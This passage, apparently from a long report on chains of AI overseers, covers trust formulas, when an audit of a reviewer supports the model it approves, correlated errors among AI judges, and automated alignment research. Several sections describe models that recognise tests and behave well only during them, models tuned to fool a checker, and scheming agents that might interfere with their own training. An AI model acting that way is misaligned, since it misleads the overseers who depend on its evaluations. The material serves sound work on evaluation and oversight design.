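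The difference matters when new evidence arrives. In the example with random false reports, a single failure by C would be much more likely if B had made up its glowing report than if the report were true. If the auditors see C fail once, the chance that the report was true therefore drops from 95% to 66%, and C's expected reliability drops from 0.93 to 0.71. Subjective logic only adds one bad outcome to the count, so its figure drops from 0.905 to 0.83. Auditors who use it would react too weakly to the first sign that B had misled them.

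### Ranking the members of a network

EigenTrust takes a different approach. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published it in 2003 as a way to reduce the number of fake files in file-sharing networks. Instead of calculating one party's trust in another, it gives each member of the network a single score that applies to everyone:

1. Each member subtracts its bad experiences with every other member from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero.
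2. It divides these results by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1.
3. A member's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the current score of the member who gave it.
4. The system repeats step 3 until the scores settle.

The repeated multiplication accounts for longer and longer chains. Suppose reviewer X gives 0.8 of its rating to Y and 0.2 to Z. Y divides its rating equally between X and Z, and Z gives everything to X. The scores settle at 0.42 for X, 0.33 for Y and 0.25 for Z.

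Two members who rate only each other could keep any score that reached them. EigenTrust therefore gives a fixed share of the total score in every round to a set of pre-trusted members. This limits what a clique can gain, but it makes the ranking depend partly on who chose the pre-trusted members and how well they chose.

X's score of 0.42 is its share of a network-wide total of 1, not how often X is right. Scores therefore generally fall as more members join. Step 2 also removes information about how good anyone is. The scores would be the same if every member's good experiences minus bad ones came to a tenth as many. Auditors could use EigenTrust to choose between reviewers, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough.

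Other methods of this kind have similar limits. Škorić and colleagues tested one on a network where every link rested on 10,000 good outcomes and no bad ones. It gave the target a score of 0.501, while subjective logic gave a belief of 0.999. The method assigned neutral ratings between members who had never dealt with each other, which pulled the average down.

### Whether indirect trust predicts direct trust

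*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) tested trust propagation against people's direct ratings of each other. The data were about 800,000 trust and distrust ratings among 130,000 users of Epinions, a product review website. The researchers hid ratings, predicted them from the rest, and compared 81 combinations of methods. They report that a few ratings per person were enough to predict trust between any two people with high accuracy, and that even a little information about distrust clearly improved the predictions.

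But their methods can use much more than transitivity. They combine four kinds of inference:

- If Ann trusts Ben and Ben trusts Cal, then Ann may trust Cal.
- If Ann and Dan both trust Ben, and Dan also trusts Cal, then Ann may trust Cal.
- If Ann trusts Ben, then Ben may trust Ann.
- If Ann trusts Ben, and Cal trusts the same people as Ben, then Ann may trust Cal.

Only the first inference goes from A to B to C. The second resembles the way shops recommend products to customers with similar tastes. High accuracy for a combination of these inferences isn't evidence that the first works well by itself.

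Guha and colleagues also compare three ways to treat distrust. A system can ignore it, discard the judgements of anyone a user distrusts, much as subjective logic does, or pass it along like trust with a minus sign. Under the third rule, distrusting someone who distrusts Cal becomes a reason to trust Cal. That would be a strange rule for auditors, because a bad reviewer's rejection of C is no evidence that C is sound.

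Accuracy figures from such studies need a baseline. In a network where 85% of ratings are positive, a program that always predicts trust is right 85% of the time. More importantly, the studies test only whether a method can predict what people say about each other. If most users trust a charming reviewer whose advice is poor, a good method will predict that they trust him. Similarly, a method could correctly predict that auditors would approve C even if C were unsound.

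Jennifer Golbeck studied social networks in which people rated how much they trusted one another. She found that short paths predicted direct ratings better than long ones, so her TidalTrust algorithm uses only the shortest paths available. This supports the idea that trust should decline with each link, but it doesn't show that the decline follows any particular formula or would be the same for AI reviewers.

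### What the number can be used for

The formulas have little theoretical support either. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, a later paper that Jøsang co-wrote, concedes that all published mathematical rules for transitive trust "must be considered ad hoc" and that any simple model of how people pass on trust will predict rather poorly.

*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* argues that no perfect rule is possible. It calls a model belief-consistent if its numbers change as a person's coherent beliefs would when evidence comes in. According to its main theorem, for which it sketches a proof, a model that allows fusion, chains of recommendations and learning cannot be belief-consistent if it also meets some natural conditions, including that fusion never increases uncertainty. Intuitively, many conflicting reports may leave you knowing no more than when you began, yet the model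 will show less uncertainty after each one. The paper also constructs a network in which a tiny error grows into an enormous one, but it considers such a network unlikely in practice and conjectures that good practical models exist.

Auditors can still learn from these calculations by changing one input at a time. In the 2006 example, their belief in C was 0.74. Without the second reviewer it would be 0.73, so testing that reviewer further has little value unless the auditors expect to trust it much more afterwards. Losing confidence in B would reduce their belief in C to 0.287, and rejecting the specialist's judgement altogether would reduce it to zero. They should therefore retest B and get direct evidence about the specialist, or find a route to C that avoids the specialist. They should also repeat the calculation with another discounting rule and another base rate. If the ranking of the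 links changes, the ranking reflects the formula more than the evidence.

A score of this kind shouldn't decide whether to approve C, partly because it may rest on a count of correct verdicts. As noted earlier, such a count can make a reviewer that approves almost everything look more reliable than it is. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* proposes treating a recommendation as evidence about the target instead. The auditors would then estimate how likely B is to approve C if C is sound and how likely B is to approve C if C is unsound, so the calculation would include B's miss rate.

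Developers who want to read expected trust as a probability also have to check it against results, just as the auditors had to check B's own probabilities. This takes a lot of models. If 8 out of 10 models with a score of 0.87 turned out to be sound, that would fit a true rate of 70% just as well as one of 87%.

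## Test whether evidence about the checker is evidence about the checked system

The auditors have tested B, but they have to decide about C. Good results for B are usually evidence in favor of any model that B approves, but sometimes B's passing an audit makes it less likely that C is sound.

### Why support may not carry over

In probability theory, one statement supports another if learning the first makes the second more likely. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) shows with a pack of cards that support isn't transitive. Someone draws a card at random. If it is a heart, it must be red, so "heart" supports "red". If it is red, the chance that it is a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so "red" supports "diamond". But if it is a heart, the chance that it is a diamond falls to zero.

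*Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* (Roche and Shogenji, 2014) gives a more familiar example. An academic philosopher is more likely than most people to have a doctorate, and people with doctorates are more likely than most to be well paid. It doesn't follow that academic philosophers are likely to be well paid, because many well-paid people with doctorates do other jobs.

The audit has the same structure. Let

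- *E* be "B passed the auditors' audit"
- *H* be "B is reliable"
- *X* be "C is sound".

We assume throughout that B has approved C. *E* supports *H* because reliable reviewers pass more often than unreliable ones, and *H* supports *X* because reliable reviewers approve fewer unsound models. The auditors want to know whether *E* supports *X*.

### When a good audit of B counts in favour of C

Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that support is transitive if the middle statement screens off the first from the last. In our case, this means that once we know whether B is reliable, its audit result makes no further difference to how likely C is to be sound. In symbols, there are two conditions:

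- P(*X* | *H* and *E*) = P(*X* | *H*)
- P(*X* | not-*H* and *E*) = P(*X* | not-*H*).

If both hold, we can calculate exactly how much the audit of B adds to the auditors' confidence in C:

1. After the audit, B is either reliable or not, so P(*X* | *E*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*X* | *H* and *E*) + P(not-*H* | *E*) × P(*X* | not-*H* and *E*).
2. Screening off lets us drop *E* wherever it appears beside *H* or not-*H*. So P(*X* | *E*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*X* | *H*) + (1 − P(*H* | *E*)) × P(*X* | not-*H*).
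3. Before the audit, P(*X*) = P(*H*) × P(*X* | *H*) + (1 − P(*H*)) × P(*X* | not-*H*).
4. Subtracting the third line from the second gives

P(*X* | *E*) − P(*X*) = [P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H*)] × [P(*X* | *H*) − P(*X* | not-*H*)].

The first bracket measures how much the audit changes the auditors' opinion of B, and the second measures how much B's reliability matters to C. If both are positive, their product is positive too, which proves Shogenji's result.

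Suppose the audit raises the probability that B is reliable from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose also that C is sound with probability 0.97 if B is reliable and 0.80 if it isn't. The probability that C is sound then rises from 0.885 to 0.953, an increase of 6.8 percentage points (0.4 × 0.17 = 0.068), compared with 40 points for B.

The difference arises because most models were sound anyway. If C had a 96% chance of being sound even with an unreliable reviewer, the same audit would add only 0.4 percentage points. Auditors would then learn more about C by examining it directly.

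The formula extends to longer chains. Suppose that B approves a second reviewer, who approves C. If each link's reliability depends only on the link before it, we multiply by one more difference in probabilities. If the second reviewer is reliable with probability 0.9 when B is reliable and 0.5 when it isn't, that difference is 0.4, and the auditors' tests of B add 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Every extra link multiplies the gain by a number below 1, unless reliability at one link guarantees reliability at the next and unreliability guarantees unreliability.

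### Support that isn't enough

The auditors may need C to be, say, at least 90% likely to be sound. As we saw with Hardwig's principle, each step in a chain can meet that threshold while the conclusion falls short. Roche and Shogenji prove that this can happen even with screening off, whatever threshold the auditors choose.

There is an exception when the middle statement guarantees the last one. If *H* were "B never approves an unsound model", then *H* and B's approval would together guarantee that C is sound. C would be at least as likely to be sound as B was to be perfect. But an audit of several hundred programs can't come close to establishing that a reviewer never makes a mistake. (Even in this case the audit may not raise the probability of *X*, for the reasons given earlier under transmission failure.)

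A minimum is sometimes easier to defend than an exact figure. Roche describes a principle from the philosopher Mary Hesse, which needs only the half of the screening-off condition that concerns a reliable B. As long as passing the audit doesn't make C less likely to be sound when B is reliable,

P(*X* | *E*) ≥ P(*H* | *E*) × P(*X* | *H*).

In the first example, this gives 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873. The auditors can claim that much without estimating what happens when B is unreliable. But 0.873 is below the 0.885 they started with, so the principle doesn't show that the audit helped. Roche makes the same point with playing cards.

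### Two questions for the auditors

To decide whether B's reliability screens off the audit, the auditors can ask two questions. If they already knew that B was reliable, would hearing that B passed the audit change their estimate of C? Would it change their estimate if they already knew that B was unreliable? Roche and Shogenji favour this test partly because people can often answer such questions without exact numbers.

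Roche proved that support still passes along when the answers aren't both "no", as long as the extra information can only help. In an example he takes from Shogenji, the Dalai Lama tells you, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi, but hearing him speak it would be further evidence even if you already knew where he lived. Something similar could happen if the auditors tested B on programs that C had written, because they would see how good the programs were while scoring B's verdicts. If the programs were good, the audit would support C both through B and directly.

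Shogenji argued that screening off normally holds for testimony, where the middle statement is what somebody reported. If B reports that C passed a test, and the auditors find out for themselves whether C passed, B's report usually provides no further evidence about C. This applies to much of what happens in a relay chain.

"Reliable" is a label that the auditors apply to B, not part of the audit result. Reviewers with that label may differ in ways that affect both their audit results and which models they approve. Learning that B passed may therefore make it more likely that B is a worse kind of "reliable" reviewer.

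### An audit that makes C less likely to be sound

Suppose that B could be one of three kinds of reviewer:

- A careful reviewer looks for real faults, including some that the auditors have missed. The auditors count those as false alarms, so a careful reviewer often fails the audit.
- A mimic has learned what the auditors look for and gives the verdicts they would give. It nearly always passes. But developers who know the auditors' standards can tune a faulty model to meet them, so the models it approves are the worst.
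- A careless reviewer approves models almost at random and usually fails.

The figures below are invented for illustration. The auditors calculate the fourth column by multiplying the second by the third and dividing the result by 0.475, the overall chance that B passes.

| Kind of reviewer | Probability before the audit | Chance of passing | Probability after passing | Chance that C is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
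| Careful | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Mimic | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careless | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The auditors might reasonably call B reliable if it is either careful or a mimic, since both are much better than a careless reviewer at matching the auditors' answers. So let *H* be "B is careful or a mimic". Then:

1. Passing the audit supports *H*, which rises from 0.60 to 0.92.
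2. *H* supports *X*. C is sound with probability 0.751 overall and 0.785 if *H* is true.
3. But passing the audit lowers the probability of *X* from 0.751 to 0.725.

Both of the auditors' premises are correct, but their conclusion is wrong. If they had used the formula for screening off, they would have expected an increase of about 2.7 points instead of a fall of 2.6. They should have preferred B to fail, because C would then have been sound with probability 0.774.

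Screening off fails because *H* groups together two kinds of reviewer, careful ones and mimics. Among reviewers that fit *H*, the two kinds are equally common before the audit, but nearly two thirds are mimics afterwards. If the auditors already knew that *H* was true, learning that B had passed would lower the probability that C is sound from 0.785 to 0.728.

A narrower definition of "reliable" doesn't solve the problem. If *H* means only "B is careful", passing raises the probability of *H* from 0.30 to 0.32, and *H* strongly supports *X*. But passing also makes it more likely that, if B isn't careful, it is a mimic rather than careless, and this outweighs the small gain. The auditors get the right answer only if they keep all three kinds of reviewer separate and average over them.

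The auditors can also change the audit. If a careful reviewer still passes half the time and a careless one a tenth of the time, passing raises the probability that C is sound only when a mimic's chance of passing is below about 68%. If the auditors could reduce that chance to 20%, perhaps by planting kinds of faults they had never used before, passing would raise the probability that C is sound from 0.751 to 0.838. They therefore need to know how often a mimic would pass, which they can't learn by testing only careful and careless reviewers. If the auditors and B share errors, the audit may reward those errors, a problem the next section covers.

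### What B's approval is worth

So far we have assumed figures for how likely C is to be sound. To calculate them, the auditors need the base rate, the share of sound models that B approves and B's miss rate, *m*. Suppose that 80% of candidate models are sound and that B approves 95% of those. Out of all the candidates, B then approves 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% that are sound and 0.20 × *m* that are unsound. The probability that an approved model is sound is

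0.76/(0.76 + 0.20 × *m*).

| B's miss rate | Probability that an approved model is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.974 |
| 60% | 0.864 |
| 100% | 0.792 |

At a miss rate of 95%, B approves sound and unsound models equally often, and the probability stays at the base rate of 0.80. At 100%, it falls slightly below the base rate, because B rejects a few sound models and no unsound ones. The 0.97 and 0.80 in the first worked example come from miss rates of 10% and 95%.

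A reviewer's miss rate depends on what the reviewer examines as well as on the reviewer itself. An unchanged reviewer may miss 10% of the unsound models in an audit and 60% of those it examines later, either because the later work is harder or because somebody has adapted the checked system to the reviewer.

### When B is audited on easier tasks

Auditors have to know the right answers before they can mark B's verdicts, so they tend to use work that people can check. In the running example, they tested B on short programs, and B then judged a model intended for months of independent research. Suppose B misses 10% of unsound models when judging them on short programs and 60% when judging them on research. Auditors who rely on the 10% figure will expect about 1 in 39 approved models to be unsound, when the true proportion is about 1 in 7.

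The audit may still be useful. Suppose reviewers that do well on short programs have a miss rate of 60% on research, and the rest have a miss rate of 95%. The second bracket of the formula is then 0.864 − 0.80 = 0.064. An audit that raises the auditors' confidence in B from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 2.5 points to their confidence in C, compared with 6.8 before. If good and bad reviewers of short programs did equally badly on research, the second bracket would be zero, and further testing on short programs would not change the auditors' confidence in C.

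The gap can be hard to notice because B's verdicts look the same in both settings. To estimate it, the auditors could give B increasingly long or difficult tasks whose answers they can still check, and see whether its miss rate rises. A steady rise would give them reason to expect a higher miss rate on research, but a constant rate wouldn't prove that B does equally well beyond the range tested.

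### When C has been trained or selected to satisfy B

A developer whose model fails B's review will usually change the model and try again. Suppose the model is unsound, B has a 10% chance of missing the fault each time, and the developer submits ten versions. If B's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

For the developer's purposes, B's miss rate has risen from 10% to 65%. A sound model is almost certain to pass within ten attempts, so the probability that an approved model is sound is now 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 0.86. After a single review, it would have been 0.974.

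The real figure could be better or worse. If B catches the same fault every time, trying again won't help unless the developer removes the fault. But a developer who sees B's reasons for rejecting each version can also learn how to hide the fault from B.

Training can make the problem much worse. If a developer rewards C whenever B approves its work, C repeats the same trial and error many thousands of times. Training strengthens whatever wins approval, including both sound work and work whose faults B can't see. In the worst case, B approves every unsound model produced this way, so its approval doesn't raise the probability that C is sound above the base rate.

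The auditors' results for B would still be correct for ordinary models. To find the miss rate that matters for C, they would have to test B on unsound models that somebody had trained or selected to pass its check. They should also ask C's developer whether anyone used B's verdicts in training and how many versions B rejected, because an approval on the first attempt is better evidence than one on the tenth.

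Adaptation can happen without training or repeated attempts. Carol, the garage owner in Christianson's example, looked after Bob's car well because she was attracted to him. She would have done so whether or not her garage was any good for other customers, so Bob's miss rate for her was 100%. Alice could have confirmed that Bob knew about cars, told the truth and had sent ten other friends to excellent garages, but she still wouldn't have known how Carol would treat a car that Alice brought in.

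Christianson uses the case to warn against assuming that trust can safely pass from person to person through reputations. Publishing Bob's recommendation more widely would send Carol more customers, but it wouldn't make the recommendation more informative. Reports from people Carol had no special reason to please would be better evidence.

### The breast implant inspections

A chain of checks failed to expose a French company that made breast implants from industrial silicone. Under the European Union's rules at the time, an independent company called a notified body checked that a manufacturer met the requirements for medical devices. To become a notified body, a company had to pass a check of its own expertise and independence. The notified body audited the manufacturer's quality system, which was supposed to ensure that each implant was safe.

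The manufacturer, PIP, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The EU Court of Justice records in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. *Business oriented EU human cell and tissue product legislation* notes that PIP held a certificate of conformity with European standards, and that surgeons on three continents had used hundreds of thousands of its implants.

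Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have found the problem if they had checked delivery notes and invoices. The German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because it considered regular announced visits sufficient when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

In a case referred by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, though they had the power to make unannounced visits. They did have a duty to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), notified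 bodies were involved to protect the people who would use the devices, and national law determined when a body that failed in its duties had to compensate them.

An announced visit shows inspectors how a factory operates when its managers expect them, and managers who are willing to deceive them have time to hide anything they don't want found. If the inspectors examine neither records nor products during such a visit, they may miss this kind of fraud almost every time, however expert they are. Good evidence that TÜV Rheinland was expert and independent would therefore have been little evidence that the implants were safe.

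A duty to act on suspicious evidence protects patients only if inspections can turn up such evidence. The invoices might have done so because they would have recorded what the company bought on ordinary days. Auditors of an AI system could similarly examine records of its everyday work kept by someone other than its developer.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can adapt to a checker without any warning if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking them which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413 did) and which came from real use (333 did).

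They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did best. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study that found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

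Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use transcripts came from public collections and may not resemble the work that any particular company's model does. The scores also depended on which model had produced those transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

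Auditors can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In each model, they found an internal pattern that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point of measurement. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of awareness in the text. The pattern also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test. When the researchers artificially strengthened it in four of the models, all four mentioned tests more often, so the pattern seems to have some influence on what models write.

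Developers see both kinds of recognition in current models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

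Recognising a test does harm only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is evidence that this happens in some models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and in which adding or removing such remarks from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

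We can estimate how this would affect B's approval. Suppose, as before, that 80% of candidates are sound, B approves 95% of the sound ones, and its usual miss rate is 10%. Now suppose that some unsound models recognise B's tests and behave perfectly during them, so B always approves them.

| Share of unsound models that adapt to B's tests | B's overall miss rate | Probability that an approved model is sound |
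|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.974 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.952 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.874 |
| All | 100% | 0.792 |

Nobody knows the share in the first column for any real group of models. An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't provide it, because AUROC here measures how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how many unsound models would use that ability to pass. If only a few would, B's approval keeps most of its value as evidence. But those few may be the models the auditors most want B to catch, and B's approval is no evidence that they are sound.

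A model's recognition that it is being tested may sometimes be harmless, even if it affects the model's behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may suspect a test simply because the task is unusually high-stakes. If the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. The problem arises when the model recognises the test from something that is present only in the test.

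More realistic tests can remove many of those clues. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares traditional alignment evaluations with real use of a deployed model. Signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the evaluations as in real use, but in simulations designed to resemble real use, they were within 2.6 times the real-use rate. These figures count only the signs that the researchers could detect.

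B may also recognise when the auditors are testing it, and might search for faults less thoroughly the rest of the time. To find out, the auditors could mix work with planted faults into the material B reviews every day, and compare the results with those of the open audit. If B missed 10% of the unsound models in the open audit and 40% in the disguised one, they should use the second figure. An approved model would then be sound with probability 0.905, so about one in ten approved models would be unsound instead of one in 39.

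## Look for errors that the overseers share

Two careful overseers are more likely to let a fault through if they tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the auditors and B each miss 10% of unsound models, and the auditors re-examine every model B approves. If their misses were unrelated, an unsound model would get past both only 1% of the time. If they always missed the same models, it would get past both 10% of the time, and the second check would add nothing. Real pairs of overseers usually fall in between.

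### What a second overseer adds

Let *m* be the miss rate of each overseer, and *r* the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0 the misses are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 the two overseers miss exactly the same models. To find how often both miss, consider only unsound models, and score each overseer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch:

1. Each overseer's average score is *m*, and the variance of its score is *m*(1 − *m*).
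2. The covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − *m*².
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so *r* = [P(both miss) − *m*²]/[*m*(1 − *m*)].
4. Rearranging gives P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

Dividing by *m* gives the chance that the auditors miss a model that B has missed:

P(A misses | B missed) = *m* + *r*(1 − *m*).

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the relation in step 2 for components with different failure rates. The last formula is easier to understand through a model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), where two agents share a single outcome with probability *r* and otherwise act independently. If B has missed a fault, the auditors are certain to miss it in the shared case and miss it with probability *m* in the independent case, so their overall probability of missing it is *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*, the same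 as in the last formula.

With *m* = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of B's misses that the auditors catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 40% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

In the earlier example, where 80% of candidate models were sound, about 1 in 39 approved models was unsound. If the auditors add a second check of the same quality and the misses are unrelated, the figure falls to about 1 in 360. With *r* = 0.3 it falls only to about 1 in 100. (Both figures assume that the two overseers reject sound models independently.)

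Lowering the overseers' miss rates doesn't solve the problem unless *r* falls too. If both miss rates drop to 1% and *r* stays at 0.3, the auditors catch 69% of B's misses, instead of the 99% they would expect from their own miss rate.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

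CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike some earlier measures.

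Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to hard questions from many fields, without showing the judges the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

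They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and doesn't establish what causes the correlation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found much the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither.

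These figures leave out how often two models are wrong together, so they aren't values of *r*. They matter most for a reviewer that checks an answer by working out its own. In the earlier model of such a reviewer, B answered 70% of four-option questions correctly, spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options and approved 10% of wrong answers. If B instead picks C's wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, it approves 18% of C's wrong answers. It approves even more if it errs more often on the questions that C gets wrong.

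Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating the judge's own answers as correct when grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A weak overseer could therefore approve a stronger model's mistakes when it shares them, and reject correct work that it couldn't do itself.

### Panels of recent models

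Two studies from 2026 measured error correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 language questions, each of which 100 people had already answered. He counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of those people. On the main set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

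*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

However many such judges a developer adds, together they can't be worth more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6, independent votes. The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

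In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. The judges picked the better of two answers in 400 pairs with a recorded correct choice. The open-weight models in the table, whose developers publish their parameters, are smaller.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
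|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The judges on the most accurate panel had the most strongly correlated errors. With an error rate of 8% and *r* = 0.56, the formula above implies that a second judge from that panel would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes. These judges made few mistakes, so the estimate of *r* is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 pairs about safety, the same three judges had an error correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

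An average over pairs can also hide how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a panel were wrong on 3.3% of 480 questions, while a simple calculation from their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.1%. The paper says that this calculation overstates the gap, and that the gap's true size is uncertain because there were so few questions that every model got wrong. It still concludes that averages understate the risk of the whole panel failing.

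### Correlated evidence in safety assessments

Overseers can share assumptions as well as mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) applies this to plans for using AI agents to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In such a plan, one generation of agents helps people study the next and produce an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, people deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors.

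Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be catastrophically overconfident even if no agent is scheming and every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten rest on the same questionable theory of how models behave, the risk is much higher than it appears.

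As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the agent isn't scheming, and has a 30% chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers would cut the chance of scheming to less than 1 in 600,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten would be reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

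This is a close relative of the double counting of shared links discussed earlier, but here the shared item may not appear on anybody's diagram. Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources:

- The agents may share weights, training data and training processes.
- The people who review their work may share biases.
- The research may share methods and concepts.

Automation makes this problem worse because agents can produce far more papers, with more hidden connections between them, than people can check. Training agents to win human approval also makes their errors more likely to be ones that reviewers overlook. The correlations between errors can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, the arguments in every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

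An agent could select a few key papers for people to examine closely. That would leave fewer correlations to work out, but people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead periodically carry out a few new studies that summarise what a large body of research has found. Another agent would test each summary by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, which writers of safety cases have proposed for the same purpose. These diagrams show how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another, but they can include only the dependencies their makers have thought of.

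The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how correlated AI research is. Experience with automated research is also more encouraging in some areas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten specific failures that benchmarks or automated audits could measure. But according to that study, its results may not extend to the open-ended, hard-to-supervise research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

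### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared training history can be hard to see even for someone who reads the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Mechanist* (2026) sets out the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, by training or instructing it.
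2. The teacher produces unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers discard any examples with formatting defects or a possible link to the trait.
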